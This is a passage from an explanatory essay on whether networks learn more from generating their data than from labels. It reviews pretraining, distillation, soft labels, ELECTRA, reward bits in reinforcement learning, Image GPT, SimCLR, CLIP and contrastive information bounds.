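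The two explanations make different predictions about the training set. If pretraining helps optimisation, pretrained networks should fit the training set better. If it acts as a regulariser, meaning something that keeps a network from fitting accidents of its training set, they should fit it no better, or worse, but do better on new digits. Most of the MNIST results pointed to a regulariser:

- Among networks with the same training loss, the pretrained ones had a lower test loss.
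- An earlier experiment had found a lower training error with pretraining when the top layer had only 20 units. Erhan and colleagues repeated it without stopping the training early, and the training error was now higher with pretraining, though the test error was still lower.
- Pretraining hurt networks with small layers, as one would expect if it restricts networks that already have little freedom.

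Erhan and colleagues suggested that a small layer can represent only the main variations in the images, few of which may matter for the label. This is the brightness problem from the previous section, in a real network. Ordinary penalties on large weights gave nowhere near the benefit of pretraining.

A regulariser should matter less as the amount of data grows. Erhan and colleagues tested whether this held for pretraining, using a practically endless supply of digits made by randomly distorting the MNIST images. They trained one group of networks for 10 million updates with labels, and another for 2.5 million updates without labels followed by 7.5 million with them. The advantage of pretraining did not shrink. The steady supply of new images left little opportunity to overfit, and pretrained networks also made fewer errors on the images they had trained on, so pretraining helped optimisation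 in this setting.

They proposed that both effects have the same cause. As training proceeds, the weights grow and gradient descent becomes less able to leave the region it is in. The earliest examples therefore have a lasting influence, and pretraining ensures that these examples lead to a region where the features describe the images well. They found some support for this by replacing one million of the 10 million training images at a time. Replacing the first million changed the final network more than replacing a million from the middle, and pretraining made the network less sensitive to such changes.

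The experiment with endless digits weakens the explanation that pretraining helped because labels carry too few bits, although it used only one random starting point per network and all its images were distortions of the same handwritten originals. If pretraining had helped only by making up for a shortage of information in the labels, a very large supply of labelled images should have reduced its advantage. Part of the benefit came from a defect of gradient descent in the deep networks of the time, which a better training method could remove without first learning anything from the images.

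### Speech

Speech recognition was the first large application of the method. In *Deep Belief Networks for phone recognition*, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton applied it to TIMIT, a standard collection of recorded sentences. The task is to identify the sequence of phones, the individual sounds of speech.

Mohamed, Hinton and Penn (2012) then measured what each part of the method contributed, in *Understanding How Deep Belief Networks Perform Acoustic Modelling*. Their network received 15 short, overlapping slices of sound, each described by 123 numbers, and chose among 183 labels for the beginning, middle and end of 61 phones. A label therefore supplied at most 7.5 bits, while the input had 1,845 numbers. Leaving out generative pretraining raised the phone error rate by about one percentage point. Depth gave a similar gain. With the number of parameters held fixed, the error rate was 24.5% for one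 layer of 2,048 units and 23.6% for four layers of 512 units.

Mohamed and colleagues justified pretraining with Hinton's fourth premise, that the causes of the input also explain the label. Another of their tests showed that irrelevant input can harm a network that learns from labels alone. They took a compact description of the sound, with 39 numbers per slice, and added 84 random numbers to each slice. The error rate rose from 24.3% to 26.3% in a network with one hidden layer, and rose less in deeper networks.

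The University of Edinburgh lecture slides *Neural Networks for Acoustic Modelling part 2* report that pretraining always lowered the error rate on TIMIT. Results on larger tasks were more impressive but less informative about pretraining. Dahl, Yu and colleagues (2011) raised the share of sentences recognised correctly in a mobile voice search task by 5.8 and 9.2 percentage points over two versions of the older technology. That technology did not use deep networks, so the comparison cannot separate the benefit of pretraining from that of depth. Groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM had similar successes. Their joint review, *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), credited pretraining with faster fine-tuning and much less overfitting.

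### Photographs and scarce labels

Photographs were harder to model than digits. In *Learning Multiple Layers of Features from Tiny Images*, Krizhevsky (2009) trained RBMs on about two million unlabelled colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, after other groups had failed to learn good features from this collection. The features in one of his RBMs copied single pixels for a long time before they turned into edge detectors. Evidently, an RBM can keep reducing its errors for a long time using the simplest kind of redundancy in an image.

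To test the features, Krizhevsky created the CIFAR-10 dataset by paying students to check the labels of 60,000 of these photographs. A classifier did far better on 10,000 RBM features than on the raw pixels, and fine-tuning those features gave his best result. Stacking layers had worked on digits, but a second layer of features brought no improvement here. Unlike the MNIST experiment, this one had forty unlabelled images for every labelled training image, so it supports Hinton's less controversial claim that pretraining helps when labels are scarce.

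A test in Hinton's tutorial supports the same point with fewer labels. The task was to estimate the angle of a face in a small picture, using 11,000 unlabelled pictures as well as the labelled ones. A standard statistical method applied to the pixels had a typical error of 16.3 degrees with 1,000 labelled pictures. The same method applied to the features of a fine-tuned deep belief net had an error of 15.2 degrees with only 100. Pretraining thus helped at least as much as a tenfold increase in labels, although the comparison does not include a deep network trained on the labels alone.

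### AlexNet wins without pretraining

Krizhevsky was also first author on the AlexNet paper. In the 2012 ImageNet competition, his team's winning entry left the correct class out of its top five predictions for 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

AlexNet avoided the shrinking gradient, one of the two problems Hinton had raised in 2006, by using rectified units. A logistic unit, which outputs σ(x), multiplies the gradient passing back through it by at most one quarter. Five layers of these units shrink the gradient at least a thousandfold, unless large weights make up for the loss. A rectified unit, which outputs max(0, x), leaves the gradient unchanged when its input is positive. On CIFAR-10, Krizhevsky and colleagues found that a four-layer convolutional network with rectified units reached a training error of 25% six times faster than one with tanh units, which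 are rescaled logistic units. They wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks otherwise. Nair and Hinton had introduced rectified units in 2010 to improve RBMs.

The winning entry did use pretraining, but with labels rather than by modelling the pixels. It averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first learned from the labels of the whole ImageNet collection (15 million images in about 22,000 categories). A single network pretrained this way had an error of 16.6%, compared with 18.2% for the standard one, but it also had an extra layer.

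Krizhevsky and colleagues left generative pretraining out of AlexNet to simplify their experiments, "even though we expect that it will help", especially if networks grew faster than the supply of labels. They did not compare AlexNet with a pretrained version, so its success without pretraining does not show that pretraining would have been useless.

### Were labels enough after all?

One reading of AlexNet's success is that labels had always been sufficient but earlier researchers had too few of them. Krizhevsky and colleagues took this view in a prologue and epilogue they later added to the paper. They wrote that deep networks had needed far more labelled data and computation, and that ImageNet was "the essential missing ingredient". ImageNet's labels supply about sixty times as many bits as those of MNIST.

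Another interpretation is that the labels still did not constrain the network enough, and that augmentation, dropout and the convolutional design supplied the rest of the constraint. The paper's experiments favour this, because the network overfitted badly without augmentation and also without dropout. The convolutional design probably mattered most of the three, judging by Zhang and colleagues' later comparison of plain and convolutional networks.

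Results on MNIST offer some evidence on whether such knowledge can replace pretraining. Hinton noted that pretraining reduced the error of backpropagation by about as much as building in knowledge of geometry did. When he added copies of the training images shifted by up to two pixels, the error of his pretrained networks fell from 1.12% to 0.65%. Adding shifted copies reduced the error of the support vector machine from 1.4% to 0.56%, below that of the pretrained networks. He presumed that the copies helped his networks less because pretraining had already captured some of the geometry.

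But pretraining could still help networks that also learned from distorted images. When Ranzato and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 600,000 distorted digits, pretraining lowered the test error from 0.49% to 0.39%. The difference was only ten test digits, but that was about a fifth of the errors. Pretraining might well have improved AlexNet a little too.

The second reading fits AlexNet better, but it does not support the conclusion that a network should learn to generate first. A few facts about images that people already knew could provide the missing constraint, and writing these into a program was much easier than having a network discover them by modelling pixels.

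Over the next year or two, computer vision researchers switched to deep networks trained on labels, and by 2015 the error rate had fallen by another factor of three. Researchers had trained one layer at a time because it was difficult to send gradients through many layers. Once backpropagation could train all the layers together, there was little reason to keep doing this, and both the method and RBMs went out of use in image recognition. Researchers still divided training into pretraining and fine-tuning, at first using ImageNet labels for pretraining. After 2018, pretraining without human labels returned on a large scale, but with new objectives and all the layers learning at once.

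## Do richer signals than a class label teach more per example?

A class name carries fewer bits than a whole image. Captions, lists of class probabilities and the words of a text fall between them, and a bare reward carries even fewer bits than a class name. The number of bits in a signal does not by itself determine how much a network learns from an example. In some experiments, networks learn more from signals with more bits, but in others the signal with fewer bits works better.

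### Soft labels from a teacher

If the probabilities in a soft label are whole percentages, there are about 4.3 trillion ways to divide 100 percentage points among ten classes, so the label has a raw size of up to 42 bits, compared with 3.32 bits for a class name. Its entropy is lower because most of these combinations would never describe a real image.

A trained network can produce soft labels for another network, a method that Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) called "distillation" in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A large network, the teacher, labels each example with its output probabilities, and a smaller network, the student, learns to match them. Given a picture of a BMW, a good teacher assigns a low probability to "garbage truck", but that probability is still many times higher than the one it assigns to "carrot". The soft label for the picture therefore also contains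 information about trucks and vegetables.

On MNIST the teacher is nearly always certain, so this information sits in very small numbers. One handwritten 2 might have a probability of 10⁻⁶ of being a 3 and 10⁻⁹ of being a 7, while for another 2 it is the other way round. The difference shows which 2s look like 3s, but numbers this small have almost no effect on the cross-entropy. Hinton and his co-authors enlarged them with a setting called the temperature, T:

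qᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the network's raw score for class i, and T = 1 gives the ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling them to sum to 1. If 2, 3 and 7 were the only classes, a temperature of 20 would turn probabilities of 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁹ into 0.27 and 0.19.

A teacher network trained on shifted copies of the digits made 67 errors on the MNIST test set. A smaller student network made 146 errors when trained on class labels alone, and 74 when it also learned to match the teacher's soft labels, the probabilities the teacher gave to each digit. In another test, every 3 was removed from the student's training images. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after one bias was adjusted to a value chosen using the test set. During training, it had learned about 3s only from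 the small probabilities the teacher gave to 3 for images of other digits.

Hinton and colleagues ran a harder test with an 85-million-parameter speech recogniser, which had to choose among 14,000 labels for every hundredth of a second of sound. They trained the network on the full set of about 700 million examples and, separately, on 3% of them.

| Training examples | Labels | Accuracy on training examples | Accuracy on new examples |
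|---|---|---|---|
| All | Class names | 63.4% | 58.9% |
| 3% | Class names | 67.3% | 44.5% |
| 3% | Soft labels | 65.4% | 57.0% |

When trained on class labels from the small set, the network overfitted so badly that the researchers had to stop training early. Soft labels recovered 87% of the accuracy lost by using less data, without early stopping. A class label chosen from 14,000 classes carries at most 13.8 bits, so the small set's 20 million class labels could supply up to about three bits per parameter, roughly 16 times as many as AlexNet had. The real figure must be much lower, because neighbouring moments of speech often have the same label.

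However, the soft labels came from a model trained on the full set, so they carried information that model had learned from the other 97% of the data. The experiment shows that a label can carry far more useful information than a class name, but making these labels first required collecting all 700 million examples.

### Counting comparisons

People can write soft labels too. Sucholutsky, Battleday and colleagues (2022), in *On the Informativeness of Supervision Signals*, worked out how much these add by counting comparisons of the form "x is closer to y than to z". They assumed that each image and each class has a position in a hidden space, where similar things are close together, and that a class sits at the centre of its images. For n images spread evenly over k classes, class names supply two sets of comparisons:

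- Each image is closer to the centre of its own class than to the other k − 1 centres, which gives n(k − 1) comparisons.
- Each centre is closer to its own n/k images than to any of the rest, which gives n²(1 − 1/k).

Soft labels rank the k classes for each of the n images, which gives nk(k − 1)/2 comparisons. The probabilities for each class also rank the images by their closeness to that class, which adds kn(n − 1)/2. The total is kn(k + n − 2)/2.

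For 100 images in ten classes, class names give 9,900 comparisons (900 + 9,000) and soft labels give 54,000 (4,500 + 49,500). The percentages in the table are shares of all possible comparisons among the images and centres.

| Images | Classes | From class names | From soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 180 (5.3%) | 900 (26%) |
| 100 | 10 | 9,900 (1.5%) | 54,000 (8.3%) |
| 100 | 100 | 19,800 (0.5%) | 990,000 (25%) |
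| 10,000 | 10 | 90 million (0.02%) | 500 million (0.1%) |

Soft labels are most valuable when there are many classes and few images of each. Sucholutsky and colleagues conclude that soft labels and class labels are comparable when examples are plentiful and classes are few, which may be why pretraining on very large sets of class names works well. The formulas support this only loosely. As the collection grows, the difference in the percentages shrinks, but with ten classes soft labels still supply about five and a half times as many comparisons as class labels.

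These comparisons also depend on one another. A hundred class names carry at most 332 bits, so most of their 9,900 comparisons must follow from the others. The rankings in a hundred soft labels could carry at most about 7,400 bits. Hinton's 1994 count of target numbers had the same weakness.

### Soft labels from people

For CIFAR-10, the researchers compared several kinds of human label, using more than a million judgements. One kind came from the votes of about 50 people per image. For another, people set a slider for each of the ten classes. They also made artificial soft labels by "smoothing", which moves some probability from the named class evenly to the others without adding any information about the image.

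The table shows the cross-entropy (lower is better) of networks trained on small sets of images. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, assigning equal probability to every class would score 2.30.

| Labels | 80 images per class | 8 images per class |
|---|---|---|
| Class names | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| Votes of about 50 people | 1.67 | 2.15 |
| Sliders for all ten classes | 1.70 | 2.12 |
| Class names, strongly smoothed | 1.71 | 2.13 |

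Human soft labels worked better than class names, but smoothing alone produced most of the gain. Much of the benefit in this test may therefore have come from making the networks less confident, which lowers cross-entropy when a network is often wrong.

Other tests showed a clearer benefit from the information itself. The researchers asked people to rate the similarity of pairs of images, then checked how well each kind of label reproduced the ratings. Human soft labels generally did better than class names, while smoothing did not help. The advantage of soft labels also grew as images differed more from the training set. But agreement with the similarity ratings fell when labels were softer than a certain point, perhaps partly because people made more errors when they had to judge every class.

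Soft labels also take more work to collect. Sucholutsky and colleagues assume that a soft label over k classes takes about k times as much work as a class name, so an annotator could provide about ten class names with the effort needed for one CIFAR-10 soft label. A richer signal per example is a clear advantage only when examples are scarcer than the annotators' time.

### Predicting the next word

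A language model learns to predict each token of a text (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, much as the pixel-by-pixel model in the first section predicts pixels. With a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, each target carries at most about 16 bits. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that this falls to about 11 bits for a model that uses only how common each token is, and to about 3 bits for most of training. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, puts the usual loss nearer 1 bit per token.

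One token therefore carries about as much as an ImageNet label at first, and less later. But a text of a thousand tokens has a thousand targets, and nobody has to label them. By the Oxford Martin estimate, GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, had about a trillion parameters and was trained on about 10 trillion tokens. At 1 to 3 bits each, those tokens supply about a million times as many bits as ImageNet's labels. In experiments on artificial data, networks could store about 2 bits per parameter, so a network of GPT-4's size could hold roughly a fifth of a bit for each training token. This reverses the shortage Hinton worried about, because the text contains more bits than the weights can hold.

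Many of those bits are useless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. But in Finzi and colleagues' comparison, text has more structure that a network can learn than images do. That structure is also unusually close to what people want from a model, and the next token is often the label itself. To predict the last word of "The farm animal that people keep for its milk is the cow", for example, a network needs the same knowledge as it would to answer a question about cows.

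This makes language models the strongest case for learning to generate first. Developers pretrain today's leading models on tens of trillions of tokens and then adjust them with far less data. The case does not carry over directly to images, because writers, like the person who says "cow" in Hinton's example, have already left out most of the visible detail, while a model of pixels has to deal with every blade of grass. LeCun (2024) went further in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, saying that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities".

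### Judging every word

Even with text, predicting missing words is not always the best way to learn. BERT, an influential language model from 2018, learned by guessing hidden tokens, about 15% of those in a passage, and was scored only on those guesses. *ELECTRA* (Clark, Luong and colleagues, 2020) replaced this with a simpler task that covers every token.

Their method works as follows:

1. Hide 15% of the tokens in a passage.
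2. Let a small network fill the gaps with plausible guesses. "The farmer milked the cow" might become "The farmer sold the cow".
3. Train the main network to say, for each token, whether it is the original or a replacement.
4. After pretraining, discard the small network and fine-tune the main one on the task.

The answer for each token is yes or no, depending on whether it was replaced. If 15% of the tokens are replacements, each answer carries 0.61 bits on average, or 61 bits for a passage of 100 tokens. The true figure is lower because the small network sometimes produces the original word. Filling 15 gaps from a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, about the size of BERT's, supplies up to 223 bits.

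The signal with fewer bits worked better. With equal computing power, ELECTRA scored 85.1 on GLUE, a standard set of language tasks, and a BERT model of the same size scored 82.2. A larger version of ELECTRA performed about as well as the best gap-filling models of the time while using less than a quarter of the computing power.

Clark and colleagues then trained intermediate versions to find the source of the gain.

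| What the network predicts | Positions scored | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|
| Original or replacement (ELECTRA) | All | 85.0 |
| The original token | All | 84.3 |
| Original or replacement | The 15% chosen for hiding | 82.4 |
| The original token, with replacements in the gaps | The 15% chosen for hiding | 82.4 |
| The original token, with blanks in the gaps (BERT) | The 15% chosen for hiding | 82.2 |

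Scoring every position accounts for most of the improvement. When only the hidden positions were scored, training on a yes-or-no answer worked as well as training to name the exact word. So the extra bits in the word's identity had no visible benefit in that comparison, perhaps because many of them distinguish between words that would fit equally well. Clark and colleagues suggest that ELECTRA also uses its parameters more efficiently because it does not have to model every word that could appear in each position.

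ELECTRA still relies partly on generation, because the small network that produces the replacements learns by filling gaps. Its guesses make the main network's task hard enough to be useful. Next-token prediction, the method behind today's language models, also scores every position, so the comparison is weaker evidence against it than against gap-filling.

### One bit per episode

Rewards carry the least information of these signals. Yann LeCun, who pioneered convolutional networks, ranked the signals by comparing intelligence to a cake. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, is the cherry, with a few bits for some of the examples. Supervised learning is the icing, with 10 to 10,000 bits per example. Learning to predict the data is the cake itself, with millions of bits per example. LeCun argued that the number of examples a large learning machine needs depends on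 how much information it has to predict (reported in Synced, 2019). His argument is close to Hinton's third premise, and the same objections apply.

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of language models that have already learned from text. The model writes several answers to a problem, a program checks each final result, and training makes the successful answers more probable. Each attempt is called an episode. In the usual method, known as policy gradient, one episode changes the parameters in proportion to

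(reward − average reward) × ∇ log p(answer)

The second factor is a gradient with one entry per parameter, but it depends only on the model and the answer it generated. Only the first factor depends on whether the answer was right. Thinking Machines Lab used this to prove that an update cannot contain more information about the scoring rule than the entropy of the first factor. When answers are scored only as right or wrong, this entropy is about one bit, regardless of the model's size.

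A pass-or-fail reward supplies a full bit per episode only if the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 10%, the average is 0.47 bits, and at 1% it is 0.08. A model that never succeeds learns nothing from the reward. Episodes are also long. If one reasoning problem takes 10,000 tokens, the reward supplies at most 0.0001 bits per token, compared with 1 to 3 for next-token prediction. Some tasks may need a million tokens.

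The limit does not apply to every form of reinforcement learning. A program could give partial credit, or the model could learn to predict its future observations as well as its reward. But in current practice, rewards supply few bits in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, learned from about 5.3 million episodes, so its rewards supplied at most about 5.3 million bits, less than half as many as ImageNet's labels.

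### A teacher that scores every word

One remedy is to combine reinforcement learning with distillation. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a teacher model's probabilities serve as a reward for each token. If the teacher assigns a token a much lower probability than the student did, training makes the student less likely to write it again. An answer with N tokens therefore gets N scores instead of one. Because the student trains on its own answers, it also practices in situations that follow its own mistakes, which would rarely appear in a teacher's solutions.

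Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, also from 2025, compared the two signals. The researchers first trained a language model on mathematics problems with ordinary rewards, which took 70 steps. They then used the improved model to teach a fresh copy of the original. The copy matched the improved model in under 10 steps, and the researchers estimated that this method used 50 to 100 times less computing power overall.

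The developers of Qwen3, a family of Chinese models, had reported a similar advantage on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Training with ordinary rewards raised a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6% and took 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised the same starting model's score to 74.4% in 1,800 hours.

As in the speech experiment, this method requires an existing teacher. In the direct comparison, the teacher's ability came from the slow method, so the 50- to 100-fold saving excludes the training needed to discover how to solve the problems. More scores also do not guarantee more learning. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that on-policy distillation works only if teacher and student reason in compatible ways and the teacher has abilities that the student's earlier training did not cover. A teacher with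 a higher test score could still lack such abilities.

### Thirteen parameters

If rewards supply so few bits, a very small change to the model should be enough to store them. One way to test this is with LoRA, a method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a small correction to them. Thinking Machines Lab found that the smallest standard correction, with 3 million parameters for a model of 8 billion, learned from rewards as well as full training did. One of its experiments had 320,000 episodes, so at one bit per episode, this correction had about ten parameters for every bit.

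Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further, reducing the number of trained parameters to as few as one. They built the correction from fixed random patterns and trained only the strength of each pattern, sharing these strengths across the network's layers. They tested a Qwen2.5 model with about 7.6 billion parameters on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems.

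| Trained parameters | Accuracy after rewards | Accuracy after worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 76% |
| 13 | 91% | 83% |
| 120 | 95% | 84% |

Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each total 208 bits, far too few to store the answers to the 7,500 training problems. The worked solutions contained many more bits than the rewards but were much less effective at this size. Training on solutions needed a correction 100 to 1,000 times larger to match the results of training on rewards.

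Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the information the bits carry. A worked solution contains both the steps that matter and incidental wording. The model cannot distinguish the two, so training pushes it to learn both. With rewards, the wording varies between attempts and its effects tend to cancel out, while anything that helps produce the right answer keeps being reinforced.

### Why a few bits can be enough

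Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed to solve GSM8K's math problems was already in the pretrained weights, and that training only had to change the style of the answers, for instance by making them longer. If pretraining has given a model 1,024 different ways of approaching a problem, 10 bits are enough to pick the best one. Labels serve the same purpose in Hinton's account when they name clusters that a network has already found.

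Several results fit this explanation. Larger models needed smaller corrections. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same accuracy, possibly because Qwen's pretraining text included similar problems. The 15-point gain may also partly reflect the test conditions. In a second set of experiments, which used a baseline from other researchers, training 13 parameters raised the same model's GSM8K score from 88.2% to 91.8%. Averaged over six mathematics tests, training 13 parameters still produced about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion. The experiments covered only mathematics, so other subjects may need larger changes.

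*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, adds that every bit from a reward is about success at the task, while most bits from next-token prediction are about other things. It also points out that rewards work badly without pretraining. Programs that learned Atari video games from rewards alone needed enormous amounts of play, because they had to learn both to see and to act from the same limited signal. Making their networks larger did not help much, because the rewards could not supply enough bits to use the extra capacity.

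The shortage of information may still limit the range of things a model learns after pretraining. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model very skilled at the tasks it rewards, but that these gains will carry over to other tasks less than the gains from pretraining did. Pretraining on next-token prediction improved models on thousands of subjects that their developers had never thought to test.

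## Which training objectives give the most useful visual features?

In *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) compared the bits in an image with the bits in its label, as Hinton had. Unlike him, they did not expect networks that predict every pixel to learn the best features. An image may contain thousands of bits, they wrote, while a class label with 1,024 possible values contains only 10, so a model that has to account for every pixel may waste its capacity on detail. They proposed that a network should learn only what different parts of the data have in common.

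### Predicting pixels in order

Pixel prediction had its most direct test in 2020 with Image GPT, a family of networks from OpenAI. Chen, Radford and colleagues, in *Generative Pretraining from Pixels*, took a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and gave it pixels instead of words:

1. Shrink each photograph to between 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 pixels.
2. Replace each pixel's colour with the nearest of 512 standard colours, so that a pixel becomes one symbol of at most 9 bits.
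3. Train the network to predict each pixel from the ones before it, in reading order.
4. Freeze the network, average the activity of a layer over all positions, and train a linear probe on the result.

At the largest size, an image has 4,096 symbols, which carry up to 36,864 bits. That is about 3,700 times as many bits as its ImageNet label carries.

Learning to predict pixels helped networks classify images. In networks of several sizes, the accuracy of a linear probe rose as the loss on new images fell during training. This supports Hinton's fourth premise. On CIFAR-10, a linear probe on Image GPT's features reached 96.3% accuracy, compared with 94% for a network pretrained on ImageNet's labels.

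The best features came from the middle of the network. Chen and colleagues suggest that the earlier layers build a description of the whole image and the later ones use it to predict the next pixel. When they fine-tuned the network, adding the pixel loss to the label loss worked better than using the label loss alone, much as it had in Hinton's best MNIST result.

But the method required a lot of compute. The largest Image GPT had 6.8 billion parameters and was trained on ImageNet and another 100 million photographs from the web. Its linear probe reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, while a competing model with 375 million parameters, which did not predict pixels, reached 76.5%. Image resolution explains part of this gap. The competing model used full-size photographs, and a smaller Image GPT improved from 60.3% to 65.2% when the width of its input images increased from 32 to 48 pixels.

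### Picking out the matching view

The rival was SimCLR, and Hinton was one of its authors. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, wrote that generating pixels is computationally expensive and "may not be necessary for representation learning". Their method is contrastive, which means that the network learns to pick the matching item out of many others:

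1. Take a batch of N images and make two altered versions, or views, of each one by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it.
2. Let the network turn each view into a list of features, and let a small second network reduce these to a list z of 128 numbers.
3. For each view, score its similarity to every other view in the batch.
4. Train both networks to give the highest score to the view that came from the same image.
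5. Discard the small network and keep the features.

For a view i whose partner is j, the loss is

−log₂ [ exp(sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)/τ) / Σ exp(sim(zᵢ, zₖ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two lists, τ is a temperature like the one in distillation, and the sum runs over all the other views. This is the usual loss of a classifier, with the other views in the place of the classes.

The alterations determine what the network learns. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can often match them by colour alone. Learning shapes then reduces the loss very little, which is the feature competition that Song and colleagues described for labels. Distorting the colours removes this shortcut. In a test with 100 passes through the data, stronger colour distortion raised SimCLR's accuracy from 59.6% to 63.2%, although it slightly lowered the accuracy of a network trained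 on labels. To choose this distortion, the researchers had to know beforehand that exact colours matter little for naming objects.

Van den Oord and colleagues had found a similar shortcut in speech recordings. Their network had to pick out the correct code for a later moment of sound from among wrong ones. When it predicted at most 20 milliseconds ahead, a linear probe on its features identified 28.5% of the phones, barely above the 27.6% for an untrained network. Predicting up to 120 milliseconds ahead raised the figure to 64.6%, compared with 74.6% for a network trained on labels. Neighbouring moments of sound, like neighbouring pixels, are so similar that a network can match them without recognising anything.

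### Writing captions or matching them

Captions can serve as a generative or a contrastive target, so they allow a fairly direct comparison of the two. OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million images and their accompanying text from the web. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) first trained a network to write each image's caption, but it learned slowly. They then tried two easier targets and measured how quickly each network learned to recognise ImageNet's classes.

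| What the network predicts | Relative speed of learning |
|---|---|
| The caption, word by word | 1 |
| Which words the caption contains, in any order | 3 |
| Which caption in the batch belongs to the image | 12 |

Predicting the full caption was the slowest objective, and its target had the most bits. CLIP's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so a ten-token caption has a raw size of up to 156 bits, while picking one caption from CLIP's batches of 32,768 takes at most 15 bits. Radford and colleagues attribute the slower learning to the great variety of comments and descriptions that can accompany the same picture. A network that writes captions has to learn this variety, including everything about the wording that the picture does not determine.

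CLIP consists of an image network and a text network, which learn to give similar lists of numbers to an image and its caption. To classify a photograph, a user feeds the class names to the text network and picks the name whose list is most similar to the photograph's. Used this way, CLIP matched the ImageNet accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard network from 2015, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images that ResNet-50 trained on.

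The speed comparison was somewhat unfair to caption writing, because its test, choosing the right class name, is almost the same task as choosing the right caption. In 2023 Tschannen and other researchers at Google repeated the comparison with equal data, computing power and network size. Networks that wrote captions were competitive at classification and better at tasks that combine images with language. Feature competition may explain this too. A network can usually pick "a brown cow behind a fence" out of thousands of random captions by detecting just the cow, but to write the caption it must also detect the colour and the fence.

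### How much can a contrastive task convey?

The 15 bits are a strict limit. Suppose a network sees an item x and N candidates, one of which is x's true partner y and the rest of which are random. The correct answer is the partner's position d, which is equally likely to be any of the N positions. Let L be the average loss in bits.

1. Before the network looks, the uncertainty about d is log₂ N bits. No network can have a loss below the uncertainty that remains after it has looked. So log₂ N − L is at most the information that x and the candidates together give about d.
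2. The candidates alone give no information about d, because without x the partner looks like any other item. All the information comes from comparing them with x.
3. x is related to the candidates only through its partner. The comparison therefore cannot reveal more than the information that x and y share.

Together these steps give

log₂ N − L ≤ I(x; y)

A loss is never negative, so the left-hand side cannot exceed log₂ N. With CLIP's 32,768 candidates, log₂ N is 15, so if the loss were 3 bits, images and captions would have to share at least 12 bits on average. If they shared 100 bits, the task could still reveal only 15 of them. Van den Oord and colleagues derived the inequality using an approximation, and Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) gave the first full proof in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*. Two views of a photograph probably share more than log₂ N bits, according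 to *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021).

SimCLR's usual batch has 4,096 images, with two views of each. Each view therefore has 8,191 candidates for its match, or 13 bits. The table compares this with the other targets. The accuracies are for linear probes, except in the first row, where the whole network learned from the labels.

| Target | Most bits it can supply | Parameters | ImageNet accuracy |
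|---|---|---|---|
| Class label | 10 per image | 24 million | 76.5% |
| Matching view (SimCLR) | 13 per view | 24 million | 69.3% |
| Matching view (SimCLR) | 13 per view | 375 million | 76.5% |
| Every pixel (Image GPT) | 36,864 per image | 6.8 billion | 72.0% |

In the table, the number of bits in the training signal does not predict accuracy. Class labels have the fewest bits but gave the best accuracy for the size of the network, while pixels have thousands of times more bits and needed by far the largest network.

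The count somewhat understates how much information SimCLR can supply, because the limit applies to a single comparison and SimCLR makes new views of each image on every pass. After 1,000 passes, an image has taken part in 2,000 comparisons, which could supply up to 26,000 bits. CLIP does not gain as much from repeated comparisons, because its captions stay the same. Alice could tell Bob once which of the 400 million captions belongs to which image, and he could then work out the answer to every comparison in training. That message takes log₂(400,000,000!) bits, or about 27 per pair.

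A defender of Hinton could also point out that a contrastive network still learns from images, because they are its inputs and shape every gradient. SimCLR is therefore evidence against the narrower conclusion that a network should learn to *generate* images, but not against learning from images first.

### Does more shared information give better features?

Contrastive learning at first seemed to be a way to make a network's features keep as many shared bits as possible, in which case the number of bits might still have been what mattered. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues tested this in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* (2019), using MNIST digits cut in half. The network had to match the top half of a digit with its bottom half, and a linear probe then tried to identify the digit from the features of the top half alone.

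One experiment used networks that are invertible by design, so the input can be recovered exactly from the features and no information is lost, whatever the weights are. A linear classifier's accuracy on these features still rose steadily during contrastive training, so the amount of information cannot be all that matters. The researchers also trained an invertible network to make the linear classifier's task as hard as possible. Its features contained exactly the same information as the raw pixels, but the classifier did worse on them than on the pixels, where it gets about 85% right.

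A useful feature has to present information in a form that a simple classifier can use, and counting bits doesn't measure this. A PNG file, for example, preserves every pixel, but a linear classifier would probably do very badly on its compressed bits.

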